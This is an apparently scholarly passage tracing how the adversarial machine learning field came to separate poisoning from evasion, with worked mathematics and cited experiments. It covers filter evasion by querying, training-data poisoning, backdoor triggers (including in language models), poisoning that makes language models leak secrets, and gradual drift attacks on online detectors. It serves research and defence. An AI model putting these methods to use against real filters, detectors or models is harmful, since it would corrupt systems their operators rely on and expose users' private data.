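A spammer who queries a filter could in principle need an impossible number of attempts. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, proved that for one common type of filter the number stays manageable. A linear classifier gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and compares the sum with a threshold $T$, so that it calls a message $x$ spam if $w \cdot x > T$. Naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters both have this form. (SpamBayes doesn't quite, because Fisher's test combines the word scores in a more complicated way.)

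In their model, the attacker has an ideal message $x^a$, such as the most persuasive version of an advert, and pays for each change to it:

$$a(x) = \sum_i a_i \, |x_i - x_i^a|$$

The attacker knows which features the filter uses and starts with one message the filter blocks and one it accepts. The attacker can also submit any other message and see the verdict. The attacker tries to find an accepted message that serves their purpose nearly as well as the best one possible. The number of queries this takes should grow only polynomially, roughly as a fixed power of the number of features.

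If the features are continuous quantities, the attacker can recover the weights almost exactly. The attacker starts from a message close to the boundary, changes one feature until the verdict flips, and then narrows down the flipping point by repeated halving. The attacker can calculate the feature's weight from the distance to that point. Once the attacker knows all the weights, the lowest-cost evasion is to change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. Lowd and Meek showed that the attacker can get as close to the minimum cost as desired.

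Most spam filters instead record only whether a word is present, so the attacker has no range of values to halve. This makes recovering the whole filter much harder. Even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. But the attacker doesn't need the whole filter. If every change counts equally, the attacker can start with the list of changes that turn the ideal message into the accepted one. The attacker then drops any unnecessary change and replaces two changes with one wherever the message still gets through. When neither step is possible, the list is at most twice as long as the shortest one that would work. If it were longer, its two weakest changes would contribute so little that a single strong change could replace them.

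Lowd and Meek also tried the method on Hotmail filters with more than 250,000 features. An attacker who tested 1,000 English words did almost as well as one who tested 23,000.

An operator could make the filter give inconsistent answers, but an attacker can repeat each query and average the results, and the deliberate errors also affect ordinary mail. A more complicated filter isn't necessarily safe either. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extends the result from linear classifiers to any classifier for which either the accepted or the rejected inputs form a convex region, meaning one without dents or holes. An attacker can still use a polynomial number of queries to find an evasion that changes the input nearly as little as possible, without reconstructing the classifier's boundary.

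## How did the distinction turn into poisoning versus evasion?

In 2006, the year Barreno and colleagues proposed the terms "causative" and "exploratory", two other teams attacked the worm detector Polygraph through its training data, but neither team used those terms.

Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006), in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, wrote about "noise injection" and polluting the data Polygraph uses to build its signatures. Their worm sends a decoy with each copy of itself. The decoy can't break into anything, but it shares some random strings with the copy it travels with. Polygraph groups similar samples before it extracts most of its signatures. Because the random strings are rarer in ordinary traffic than the strings the worm needs, Polygraph tends to group each worm with its own decoy instead of with other worms. The resulting signature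 describes one copy of the worm and misses the rest.

Polygraph's designers had reported that it could cope with samples that were 80% noise. With one decoy per worm, which is 50% noise, the attack spoiled all three of Polygraph's signature types in 44% of one set of trials and 20% of another. With two decoys per worm, those rates rose to 62% and 85%.

Researchers today would call this poisoning, but Perdisci and colleagues placed it in "the larger field of IDS [intrusion detection system] evasion". That makes sense if one names an attack by its purpose, since the worm's author corrupts the signatures to get past them.

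Newsome and colleagues used the word "poisoning" that year, but more narrowly than it is used now. Polygraph keeps a suspicious pool and an innocuous pool of training samples. "Suspicious pool poisoning" meant getting samples that weren't worms into the suspicious pool, and "innocuous pool poisoning" meant planting samples in the innocuous pool. The red herring attack needed neither, because every sample in it was a real worm in the correct pool. Newsome and colleagues also called an adversary "elusive" if it disguised samples to get past a finished classifier, and "delusive" if it supplied correctly labelled samples that misled the learner.

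In 2009, Rubinstein and others published a paper whose title referred to the "poisoning of anomaly detectors". It presented a defence called ANTIDOTE. Its authors included Nelson, Joseph and Tygar, who had helped to introduce the term "causative" three years earlier. *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field's first decade by Biggio and Roli (2017), describes the attack as adding useless extra traffic to the network data on which the detector trains.

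In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov used the Berkeley taxonomy to describe poisoning as the kind of causative attack that injects specially crafted examples into the training data. A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. They trained one on 100 images of handwritten digits, for example to tell 7s from 1s. Their attacker copies a 7, labels it as a 1, and repeatedly adjusts its pixels in the direction that most increases the classifier's errors on a separate set of images. In the runs they show, a single planted image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. This attacker knows all the training data and chooses the planted image's label, which an outsider attacking a spam filter usually can't do.

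The two words still overlapped. The 2012 paper cites a 2010 study by Kloft and Laskov first as earlier work on poisoning and later as earlier work on "evasion of learning algorithms". Kloft and Laskov had studied a detector that flags anything too far from the average of its recent data, and an attacker who gradually shifts that average. Either word fits if the attacker does this so that a later intrusion will look normal.

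### Evasion at test time

Writers on spam and intrusion detection had long used "evade" to mean getting past a detector by any means. In 2013, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, by Biggio, Corona and colleagues, narrowed the meaning to attacks in which the adversary's capability "is limited to modifications of test data". A footnote mentions attackers who can manipulate training data but leaves them to other work. The definition was still based on what an attacker can do, but the title also specified when the attack happens.

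Probing also came to be treated as preparation for an attack. In 2006, probing a detector was itself an exploratory attack. The 2013 paper lists the classifier's answers to chosen inputs among the things an attacker may know, along with the training data and the type of algorithm. An attacker who doesn't have the model can collect similar data, label it by querying the real classifier, and train a stand-in to practise on before sending the altered input, which is the attack itself.

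The 2013 paper also showed that nonlinearity alone doesn't protect a classifier from evasion. Earlier methods, such as Lowd and Meek's, covered linear classifiers, and the later extension to convex regions still left out most nonlinear ones. Biggio and Roli recount that Šrndić and Laskov tested a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files and got only 0.025% of their samples past it, even with their most aggressive strategy. Šrndić and Laskov suspected that the nonlinearity protected the detector, but they had designed their attack in a way that suited linear classifiers. The 2013 paper, which they co-wrote, used a method that follows the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the input lower its malice score fastest. This method easily evaded nonlinear support vector machines and neural networks.

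*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, a 2014 chapter by many of the same researchers, assigns poisoning to the training phase and evasion to the deployment phase, and adds privacy breaches as a third threat.

### Did the field begin in 2014?

Meanwhile, Szegedy and others had found much the same weakness in deep networks, the many-layered neural networks that had become the best image classifiers. According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to learn what a network relies on when it recognises an object, and weren't studying security. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would change the network's answer. They expected a different background or a distorted object, but the changes were almost invisible. They called the altered images adversarial examples.

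*SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of security and privacy in machine learning, describes how quickly others built on this. Goodfellow and others made adversarial examples in a single step, and a good classifier of handwritten digits got 89.4% of them wrong. Kurakin and others printed adversarial images and photographed the printouts, and the photographs still fooled an image classifier. Sharif and others fooled a face recognition system with patterned spectacle frames. Papernot and others made a network trained by MetaMind, an online service, misclassify 84% of their altered inputs without knowing its design, parameters or training data.

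None of these attackers altered the training data, and test-time attacks soon dominated the subject. Biggio and Roli count more than 150 papers on adversarial examples and defences against them, published in about two years. *When Not to Classify* (2017) lists data poisoning, reverse engineering and test-time evasion as the prominent types of attack, and introduces evasion with "perhaps most importantly".

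Many of the newer papers cited little from before 2014. Biggio and Roli call the belief that the field began then the "primary misconception" about adversarial machine learning. They date the field to 2004, when Dalvi and others studied evasion of spam filters. Lowd and Meek followed soon after. Biggio and Roli also point to a 2007 workshop on the subject and ideas that deep learning researchers later rediscovered, such as practising an attack on a stand-in classifier.

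Biggio has a personal interest in the question because he co-wrote much of the earlier work, but the publication dates support the argument. Lowd and Meek had even called their 2005 paper *Adversarial Learning*. The 2014 finding was new in a narrower sense, because an adversarial image can look unchanged, whereas a padded spam message looks odd to anyone who reads it. Biggio and Roli agree that this surprised people and that Szegedy and others found it independently.

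For attacks on training, even 2004 is too late. Papernot and colleagues cite a result that Kearns and Li published in 1993. Suppose an adversary can corrupt each training example with probability $\beta$. No learner can then guarantee an error rate of $\epsilon$ unless

$$\beta \leq \frac{\epsilon}{1+\epsilon}$$

For a learner to reach an error rate of 10%, the adversary must control no more than about 9% of the training data. Kearns and Li called the errors this adversary introduces "malicious", so the idea of an attacker who writes training data is older than the spam filters in these experiments.

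### Sorting attacks by stage

Papernot and colleagues sorted attacks by whether they happen during training or inference (their name for test time). They wanted to cover the whole path that data takes through a system, because earlier work had mostly considered the learning algorithm alone. In a self-driving car, for example, a camera photographs a road sign, software turns the photograph into pixel values, the model classifies the sign, and the car brakes. An attacker may be able to interfere at any of these points. Someone who can change only the physical sign has a harder task than someone who can edit the pixel values, because the change must still work after the camera photographs it.

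Under training, they list reading the training data, altering it, and tampering with the learning algorithm. They describe poisoning as inserting, editing or removing training examples, which is broader than the 2012 definition, which covered only injecting new ones.

The paper's terms for attacks at inference are less settled. The introduction uses "exploratory" only for attacks that make a model produce chosen outputs, and "oracle attacks" for those that extract the model by querying it. Later in the paper, "exploratory" covers every attack at inference, including those that only gather information. The narrower use is nearly the opposite of the 2006 meaning, which was about finding something out.

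Biggio and Roli then explicitly equated causative attacks with poisoning and exploratory attacks with evasion. They describe a causative attacker as able to manipulate both training and test data, and an exploratory attacker as able to manipulate only test data. They write that these scenarios are "more commonly known as poisoning and evasion attacks". Their survey also uses the terms "training-time poisoning" and "test-time evasion".

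### What changed with the words

The Berkeley taxonomy sorts attacks by what the attacker can influence, while the newer terms sort them by when the attack happens. The two usually agree, but they differ on an attacker who only reads the training data. Papernot and colleagues count this as the weakest kind of attacker on training, since the data can be used to build a stand-in model. In the Berkeley taxonomy, the same attacker is exploratory. Sorting by stage helps an operator decide where to restrict access, but not whether to trust the model, which depends on whether the attacker changed the data.

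Papernot and colleagues also mention attackers who use "crafted inputs submitted at runtime" to slowly alter a model that keeps training while in use. Like the reordered watch messages, these inputs arrive at test time but are part of an attack on training.

The word "evasion" also left no room for attackers who want information. Lowd and Meek's attacker recovered a filter's weights in order to get spam past it. Once companies began to sell access to models over the internet, the weights were worth stealing for their own sake. Papernot and colleagues describe an attack by Tramèr and others that recovers a model's parameters by solving equations. A logistic regression, for example, is a linear classifier that turns its weighted sum into a probability $p$. If the service returns $p$ for an input $x$, then

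$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + b$$

Each query gives one linear equation in the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. A model with 100 features has 101 unknowns, so if the service doesn't round its answers, an attacker can copy the model exactly with 101 suitable queries, without carrying out an evasion attack.

The same is true of an attacker who extracts medical information from a hospital's spam filter. Biggio and Roli's summary of attacks therefore has an entry separate from evasion for stealing a model and recovering private data from it, although all of these attackers work only with test inputs. This improved on the 2010 definition of exploratory attacks, which left out both stealing a model and recovering its data.

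The translation was less helpful for causative attacks, because it hid what the attacker does after training. Biggio and Roli's definition covers test data too, but their summary lists poisoning only under training data. That fits the 2012 experiment with handwritten digits, where the attacker has nothing more to do after planting an image, since any error on anyone's digits counts as success. But it is a poor fit for the red herring attack, because the worm's author still has to release worms without the unneeded strings. Backdoors, which Biggio and Roli also class as poisoning, have no effect until an input contains the trigger.

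Papernot and colleagues describe a similar attack on a spam filter. The spammer puts the same keyword in many of the training messages, then leaves it out of later spam. They give this as an example of modifying the training distribution, even though the spammer benefits only when the later messages arrive. An operator who takes "training-time attack" literally may inspect the training data but never look for the later messages that exploit the altered filter.

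## Are poisoning and evasion two different problems?

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, describe research on attacks as "largely partitioned" into evasion and poisoning. But both attackers look for the most damaging change they can make within some limit, and Biggio and Roli write both attacks as versions of one optimisation problem. The versions differ in whether the model stays fixed while the attacker searches.

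### A search inside a search

An evasion attacker starts with an input $x$ whose true class is $k$, and with a finished model that gives each class $l$ a score $f_l(x)$. The attacker looks for an altered input $x'$ that solves

$$\max_{x'} \left( \max_{l \neq k} f_l(x') - f_k(x') \right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x') \leq d_{max}$$

The expression in brackets is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the right class, so the model makes a mistake when it is positive. The limit $d_{max}$ keeps the altered input close to the original. With a neural network, the attacker can search for such an input by following the gradient. The model's parameters stay the same throughout, and the attacker solves a separate problem for each input.

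A poisoner chooses a set of planted examples, $X_p$, which do their damage only after the defender has trained on them:

$$\max_{X_p} L(V, f_p) \quad \text{where} \quad f_p = \arg\min_{f \in \Omega} \sum_{(x,y) \in X \cup X_p} \ell(y, f(x)) + \lambda \rho(f)$$

Here $V$ is a set of clean examples on which the attacker measures the loss $L$. The right-hand side is the ordinary training formula with the attacker's examples added to the training data. Researchers call this a bilevel problem because the attacker has to solve the defender's training problem to evaluate any choice of $X_p$. The attacker also can't optimize each planted example separately, since they all affect the same parameters.

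A toy malware detector gives every file a suspicion score and blocks files that score above a cut-off, set halfway between the average harmless file and the average malicious file in its training data. With 100 harmless files averaging 2 and 100 malicious files averaging 8, the cut-off is 5. An attacker whose malicious file scores 6.5 can evade the detector by rewriting the file until it scores below 5. A poisoner instead leaves the file unchanged and adds 20 files to the training data that score 26 and are labelled "harmless". The harmless average rises to $(100 \times 2 + 20 \times 26)/120 = 6$, and the cut-off rises to 7. The file now gets through, and so does every other malicious file that scores between 5 and 7, including those sent by other attackers.

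This poisoner can plan the attack by hand because training consists of computing two averages. For a support vector machine, the slope of the training loss is zero at the end of training, and an attacker can use that fact to calculate how the model would shift if a planted example moved. The attacker still has to retrain the model repeatedly as the planted examples change, so poisoning takes much more computation than evasion. For deep networks the calculation is too slow and unstable. Biggio and Roli describe a workaround that traces the training steps backwards, but according to Fowl and colleagues, its inventors found it ineffective against deep networks.

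### How much bad data makes learning impossible?

A poisoner with unlimited computing power could solve the bilevel problem. Kearns and Li allowed for such an opponent in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, and their adversary also knows the correct rule and the learner's internal state. They proved that if the contamination rate $\beta$ is $\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$ or higher, no learner can guarantee that, with high probability, its error rate will be below $\epsilon$ on genuine examples of each class, whatever distribution they come from. For an $\epsilon$ of 10%, that limit is about 9.1%.

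The proof uses two worlds that produce the same training data. Suppose adverts are always spam and personal letters always ham, but loan offers and surveys could be either. In world A, loan offers are spam and surveys are ham. In world B, the reverse is true. In both worlds, one of these two types makes up 10% of the genuine spam, and the other makes up 10% of the genuine ham.

In world A, 1,000 genuine spam messages consist of 900 adverts and 100 loan offers, and the adversary adds 100 surveys. In world B, they consist of 900 adverts and 100 surveys, and the adversary adds 100 loan offers. The spam pile therefore holds 900 adverts, 100 loan offers and 100 surveys in both worlds. The genuine ham consists of 900 letters plus 100 surveys in world A or 100 loan offers in world B, and the adversary adds 100 messages of the other type, so the ham piles also match. The learner can't distinguish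 the two worlds, and a filter that is correct in one misclassifies 10% of the genuine spam and 10% of the genuine ham in the other. The adversary wrote 100 of the 1,100 messages in each pile. In general, the piles match when the adversary's share of each pile, $\beta$, equals the share made up of genuine messages of the disputed type, $(1-\beta)\epsilon$. Setting $\beta = (1-\beta)\epsilon$ gives the bound.

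A larger sample doesn't help, because it contains the same types of message in the same proportions. Learning also requires many more examples just below the limit. *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* shows that if the contamination rate is $\Delta$ below the limit, the learner needs on the order of $\epsilon/\Delta^2$ examples, plus a term that depends on how flexible the model is. For $\epsilon = 0.1$, the first term grows from about 1,000 to about 100,000 when $\Delta$ falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

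Random errors do far less harm. Kearns and Li cite a result by Angluin and Laird that, for some kinds of rule, a learner can cope with randomly flipped labels at any rate below one half. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) calls such errors "benign" noise. Kearns and Li also show that a learner can cope with a malicious adversary whose share of the data, $\beta$, is below $\epsilon/4$. Given enough data, a model that disagrees with the fewest examples will probably succeed, although finding that model may take impractically long.

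The bound doesn't explain why SpamBayes failed so badly in the dictionary attack. At 1% contamination, it only rules out guaranteeing an error rate below about 1%, but the attack with the Usenet word list made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Most of that damage came from the way SpamBayes learns, and a better learner could in principle have avoided it. The bound also concerns only the overall error rate. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) points out that classic results of this type don't cover an attacker who wants a mistake on one particular input, such as a rival's bid.

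### One geometric argument for both attacks

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) does cover that attacker, and it uses the same mathematics, called concentration of measure, for both poisoning and evasion. For example, in 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads is almost always within 150 of 5,000. Half of all possible sequences have at least 5,000 heads, and almost every other sequence can be turned into one of these by changing at most 150 tosses. More generally, if an object consists of $n$ independent parts, any set of outcomes that isn't too improbable lies within roughly $\sqrt{n}$ changes of almost every outcome.

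For evasion, the object is an input with $n$ independent features, and the set is all the inputs the model gets wrong. If the model is wrong on even 1% of inputs, an attacker can move almost any input into this set by changing on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ features.

For poisoning, the object is the whole training set, and its parts are the $m$ training examples. The set is now all the training sets that would produce a model that is wrong about a chosen input. Suppose that an ordinary random training set has probability $p$ of producing such a model. The attacker can raise that probability to at least $1-\gamma$ by replacing at most

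$$b = \sqrt{m \ln \frac{1}{p\gamma}}$$

examples. If $p$ and $\gamma$ are both 1%, this comes to about 300 examples out of 10,000, or about 3,000 out of a million. As the training set grows, the attacker needs more examples but a smaller share of the total, falling here from 3% to 0.3%. If the model would have been wrong only once in a million training sets, the attacker needs about 430 of the 10,000.

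Every replacement has the correct label, so checking labels by hand wouldn't catch the attack. Kearns and Li's adversary, by contrast, relied on mislabeling surveys.

This is consistent with Kearns and Li's finding that learners can tolerate a fixed share of bad data. With enough clean data, the probability $p$ of a poor overall error rate can become so small that $\ln(1/p)$ grows in proportion to $m$, and the attacker then has to replace a fixed share of the examples. Guarantees about a single chosen input are usually much weaker.

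However, the attacker must see the complete training set before choosing which examples to replace, while someone who sends junk mail to a spam filter sees almost none of it. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that attackers in earlier work who had to decide about each example without seeing later ones could raise the error only roughly in proportion to the share of examples they controlled. The proof shows only that a damaging set of replacements exists, but *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gave poisoning and evasion attacks that run in polynomial time.

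The evasion half of the argument depends on a less certain assumption. The poisoning half requires only that training examples are drawn independently, which learning theory normally assumes. But the pixels of a photograph are far from independent, and Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether natural images are concentrated in this way.

### Using evasion to poison, and defending against both

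Fowl and colleagues poisoned deep networks without solving the bilevel problem. They trained a network on clean images and kept it fixed. They then altered each training image slightly so that this network would misclassify it, as in an evasion attack. Finally, they trained networks from scratch on the altered images with their original labels.

On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, a network trained on clean data classified 94.56% of test images correctly. A network of the same design trained on the altered images classified only 6.25% correctly, which is worse than guessing. Random noise of the same size lowered accuracy only to 90.52%. Four other network designs did about as badly on the altered images, although the attack was not tailored to them. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, accuracy fell from 66.56% to 1.45%. *Poisons that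 are learned faster are more effective* (2022) recreated the CIFAR-10 attack and reported an accuracy of 8.2%.

Fowl and colleagues explain the effect by the features that the alterations add. A network may detect ostrich features in an altered image of a hen, even though a person still sees a hen. A network that trains on many such images learns to associate ostrich features with the label "hen". When Fowl and colleagues relabelled each altered image with the class that the first network assigned to it, networks trained on the relabelled images did almost as well as those trained on clean ones, which supports the explanation.

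In the main experiments, Fowl and colleagues altered every training image. When they altered only some, the effect was the same as leaving those images out of training. The method is therefore a poor choice for an outsider who controls 1% of the data. It suits someone who wants to publish images without letting others train on them, such as a social media company protecting its users' photographs. In a face recognition test, Fowl and colleagues altered only the protected users' photographs, and the network's accuracy on those users fell from 86% to 8%.

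If evasion techniques can poison a model, a defence against evasion might also protect it from poisoning. In adversarial training, the defender repeatedly replaces each training example with the most misleading version nearby and trains the model to classify that version correctly. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, proved that this limits the harm from poisoning that changes each example only slightly and leaves its label correct. Let $D$ be the clean data, $\hat{D}$ the poisoned data, and $r$ the furthest that the attacker can move an example. For any model $f$,

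$$R(f, D) \leq R_{adv}(f, \hat{D})$$

where $R$ is the average loss on the examples as they are, and $R_{adv}$ is the average of the worst loss within distance $r$ of each example. The reason is simple. If the attacker moved an example by at most $r$, then the clean original is within $r$ of the poisoned version. A model that does well everywhere within that distance therefore also does well on the original.

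Tao and colleagues use a simplified classification task to show how adversarial training limits the damage from poisoning. One strong clue averages $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other, while 10,000 weak clues each average $+0.01$ and $-0.01$. Every clue varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier uses all the clues and is right 92% of the time. A poisoner shifts each weak clue in the training data by 0.02, so that it points to the wrong class. The best classifier for the poisoned data is right only 50% of the time on clean data, because the misread weak clues cancel out the strong one. Adversarial training makes the classifier rely on the strong clue alone, which raises its accuracy on clean data to 84%.

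The guarantee fails if the defender assumes a smaller $r$ than the attacker uses, and it becomes loose if the defender assumes a much larger one. It doesn't cover false labels or heavily altered examples, such as the dictionary attack's enormous messages. Adversarial training also usually reduces accuracy on clean data. *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks* (2023) examines poisoning aimed at adversarial training itself, and cites research on a trade-off between resisting adversarial examples and resisting backdoors.

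### Backdoors

A backdoor attacker has to alter the training data and later put a trigger in the test input. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), uses this to distinguish backdoors from two other kinds of attack, which require altering only the training data. One aims to cause as many errors as possible, and the other aims to cause errors on particular clean inputs.

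To plant a backdoor in a classifier of road signs, for example, the attacker adds a small sticker to some training pictures of stop signs and labels them "speed limit". The network learns to classify signs with the sticker as speed limits, but it still recognizes stop signs without one. The attacker can then trigger the error by putting the sticker on a real stop sign. The trigger can also be a faint pattern blended into the whole image, or an ordinary object, such as sunglasses on a face. In a language model, it can be a word or phrase.

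An evasion attacker takes the model's parameters as given and searches for a change to the input that will fool the model. A backdoor attacker picks the change first, then poisons the training data so that this change will fool the trained model. Fooling the model at test time can then be very easy.

For example, a spammer could plant a backdoor in SpamBayes with fifteen invented words. SpamBayes gives a word it has never seen a neutral score of 0.5 and ignores it, so adding the invented words to an advert doesn't change the advert's score. But if 100 harmless messages containing all fifteen words are added to the training data as ham, each word's score drops to about 0.002. With the fifteen words added, the short advert that scored 0.9996 in the earlier example scores about 0.06 and reaches the inbox. The spammer doesn't have to query the filter or guess which words lower a message's score.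 The hard part is getting users to accept the 100 messages as good mail.

Testing the filter on ordinary mail wouldn't reveal the backdoor, because ordinary mail doesn't contain the invented words. This especially helps an attacker whom the victim has hired to train a model. Cinà and colleagues point out that a customer would reject a model with poor accuracy, so a dishonest trainer can't simply maximise its errors. A backdoored model, however, can pass the customer's tests. But the trigger also gives the defender another chance to stop the attack, since removing it from the test input makes the planted behaviour harmless.

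### Poisoning that makes a model leak

Cinà and colleagues left privacy out of their summary of poisoning because they knew of no poisoning attack that violated it. The 2014 chapter on support vector machines had already described one, in which an attacker planted PDF files to learn about other people's files. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) has since shown how to do something similar to language models.

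The attacker wants a secret in somebody else's training record, such as a social security number on a form. They know the layout of the form but have never seen the number. Before training, they plant decoy records with the same layout and random numbers, and they arrange for training to raise the model's loss on the decoys. (A language model's loss on a text is high when it assigns the text a low probability.) The victim's ordinary training on the genuine record lowers the loss on the real number. The trained model therefore assigns a high probability to the real number and very low probabilities to similar numbers, which means that it has memorised the secret. The attacker then gives the model the beginning of the form and lets it fill in the rest.

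An attacker who controls the training procedure can easily raise the loss on the decoys by reversing the direction of the parameter updates for those records. Al Mamun and colleagues also found a way to do it with data alone, by putting a short string of tokens in front of each decoy. They chose the string so that ordinary training on the result moves the parameters in nearly the same direction as a reversed update. To choose it, the attacker needs a stand-in model with the same architecture as the victim's. The attack extracted up to 100% of the secrets from language models with control of the training procedure, and up to 86% with data alone.

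Differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the parameters and adds random noise, stopped the models from writing out the secrets. But it didn't remove the difference in loss between a real number and its neighbours. An attacker who can ask for the model's loss on a given text can try out candidate numbers $s$ and compute

$$\frac{\text{average loss on the neighbours of } s - \text{loss on } s}{\text{loss on } s}$$

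The real number tends to have the highest value. Al Mamun and colleagues recovered secrets this way at noise levels that left the models usable, and the noise needed to prevent recovery made the models much worse. The method works only if the model's operator reveals losses or equivalent probabilities and the list of candidates is short enough to search.

The queries in this attack are the same kind an exploratory attacker would use to extract training data. They work so well here because the attacker prepared the model beforehand, though the model's answers need not be wrong.

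### What the attacker does to the evidence

Several of the usual contrasts between poisoning and evasion do not always hold. Poisoning is usually harder to compute, but Fowl and colleagues avoided the extra computation by attacking a fixed model. Its effects are usually wider, but a poisoner can also target a single message. Defenders can sometimes use the same training method against both.

The two problems differ in principle because a poisoner can destroy the evidence the model learns from. In Kearns and Li's two worlds, the planted messages make it impossible to tell which types of message are really spam. An evasion attacker can disguise a loan offer but leaves the training data intact, so the learner can still learn whether loan offers are spam.

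Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, make this precise for linear classifiers. The number of training examples a learner needs depends on how flexible its models are. The standard measure of flexibility, the VC dimension, is $d+1$ for linear classifiers with $d$ features, and they proved that the corresponding measure is still $d+1$ when the learner faces an evasion attacker who can move each test input a limited distance. The attacker may lower the best accuracy any linear classifier can reach, but the learner doesn't need more data to get close to that best. With some other types of model, it may need far more data. If a poisoner exceeds Kearns and Li's limit, however, no amount of data is enough.

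The order of events also affects what an operator can test. They can try evasion attacks on a finished model, because real attackers will face the same parameters. Tests on clean inputs can't rule out a backdoor, since the operator doesn't know the trigger. Backdoors and loss landscape poisoning both need suitable inputs after training, but they are still causative attacks because they depend on how the attacker changed the model before anyone used it.

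## What happens to the distinction when a system never stops learning?

A backdoor attacker poisons the training data first and sends the trigger later, which assumes that training ends at some point. An online learner goes on updating its model from the data it meets in use. If $f_{t-1}$ is the model just before input number $t$ arrives, then

$$f_t = H(f_{t-1}, x_t, y_t)$$

The model $f_{t-1}$ classifies the message $x_t$, and the learner then uses $x_t$ and its label $y_t$ to produce $f_t$. The message is therefore a test input for $f_{t-1}$ and a training example for $f_t$. Whoever writes it can try to exploit $f_{t-1}$, alter $f_t$, or both.

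Barreno and colleagues wrote in 2006 that online learning helps a system adapt but "potentially simplifies causative attacks", because an attacker has a chance to steer how the model changes. They added that gradual attacks might be hard to detect. Kloft and Laskov (2010) allowed for this in their summary of the Berkeley taxonomy in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. They call an attack during training causative, but say that an attack during deployment can be either causative or exploratory.

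### Dragging an average

Both teams studied one of the simplest online learners, a detector that keeps a running average of past inputs and flags anything further than a distance $r$ from it. Suppose the detector looks only at the length of web requests, its average over 1,000 requests is 500 bytes, and $r$ is 100 bytes. To send a malicious request of 800 bytes without being flagged, an attacker first has to raise the average to 700.

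The detector trains only on requests that it has accepted as normal, but the attacker can still raise the length limit by sending a harmless request of 600 bytes, the longest that the detector accepts. The average rises to about 500.1 bytes, so the next request can be 600.1 bytes long, and each further request can raise the limit again. Kloft and Laskov describe this attacker as having permission to append data but not to write it, because the attacker can send traffic, like anyone else, but can't edit the detector's records.

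If the detector remembers everything, each new request counts for a little less than the one before. After $n$ ordinary requests, $m$ attack requests shift the average by

$$r\left(\frac{1}{n+1} + \frac{1}{n+2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n+m}\right) \leq r \ln\left(1 + \frac{m}{n}\right)$$

To shift the average by $D$ times the radius $r$, the attacker therefore needs at least $n(e^D - 1)$ requests, a number that grows exponentially with $D$. Barreno and colleagues gave this bound in 2006 and credited it to Nelson's earlier work. The bound makes distant targets hard to reach, but a detector with a long memory also adapts very slowly to legitimate changes in traffic. After a million requests, its average would barely move if a website redesign made all requests longer.

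The obvious fix is to average only a fixed number of requests and drop an old one whenever a new one arrives. Kloft and Laskov showed that this removes most of the protection. Each attack request now shifts the average by $r/n$, however many came before it, so the shift grows linearly. With $n = 1{,}000$, the attacker needs about this many requests:

| Shift in the average | Detector remembers everything | Detector averages 1,000 requests |
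|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 2 radii (the 800-byte request) | 6,400 | 2,000 |
| 3 radii | 19,100 | 3,000 |
| 5 radii | 147,400 | 5,000 |

The linear figures are based on a detector that makes room for each new point by removing one at the current average. Removing a random point gives the same result on average. Kloft and Laskov also tried removing the old point nearest to the new one, which should preserve the variety of the data and make the attack harder. In simulations with 100 stored points and up to 100 features, the shift still grew linearly, and with many features this rule was even less secure than removing a point at the average.

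A detector that trains on the attacker's data only once can move by at most one radius, even if the attacker sends a million points, because every point has to lie within the original boundary. Each retraining moves the boundary, so the next points can lie further out. In the version that Barreno and colleagues analyse, the attacker can send several points between retrainings, and spreading the points over more retrainings reduces the number needed. With no genuine data, moving the detector three radii takes at least 27 points over four rounds of training, but the bound falls to about 10 points over ten rounds.

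These calculations leave genuine traffic out of the stream during the attack, which favours the attacker. Kloft and Laskov therefore also considered an attacker who writes only a share $\nu$ of the incoming data. Genuine requests keep pulling the average back towards its starting point, and the pull gets stronger as the average moves away. The expected shift, measured in radii, levels off at

$$\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

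An attacker who sends 10% of the traffic can expect to shift the average by at most 0.11 radii, no matter how long the attack lasts. Shifting it by two radii requires two thirds of the traffic. The window size affects only how quickly the attacker reaches the limit.

That limit depends on the assumption, which Kloft and Laskov call artificial, that the detector keeps accepting all genuine traffic. In the web example, once the average has reached 700 bytes, the detector rejects ordinary 500-byte requests and no longer learns from them, so they stop pulling the average back. But the operator would also see many false alarms. Kloft and Laskov find that suspending learning when the false alarm rate gets too high also makes the attack much less effective.

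### Boiling the frog

In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) tried a gradual attack on a more realistic detector that monitors an internet provider's backbone for denial-of-service attacks (floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a victim). Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, and the detector uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation. On Abilene, an American research network, four patterns were enough. The detector raises an alarm when a large part of the current traffic doesn't fit these patterns.

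Before launching the flood, the attacker sends extra traffic, called chaff, along the same route, which makes traffic there vary more. PCA bases its patterns on variation, so the patterns shift towards that route and the flood looks more normal.

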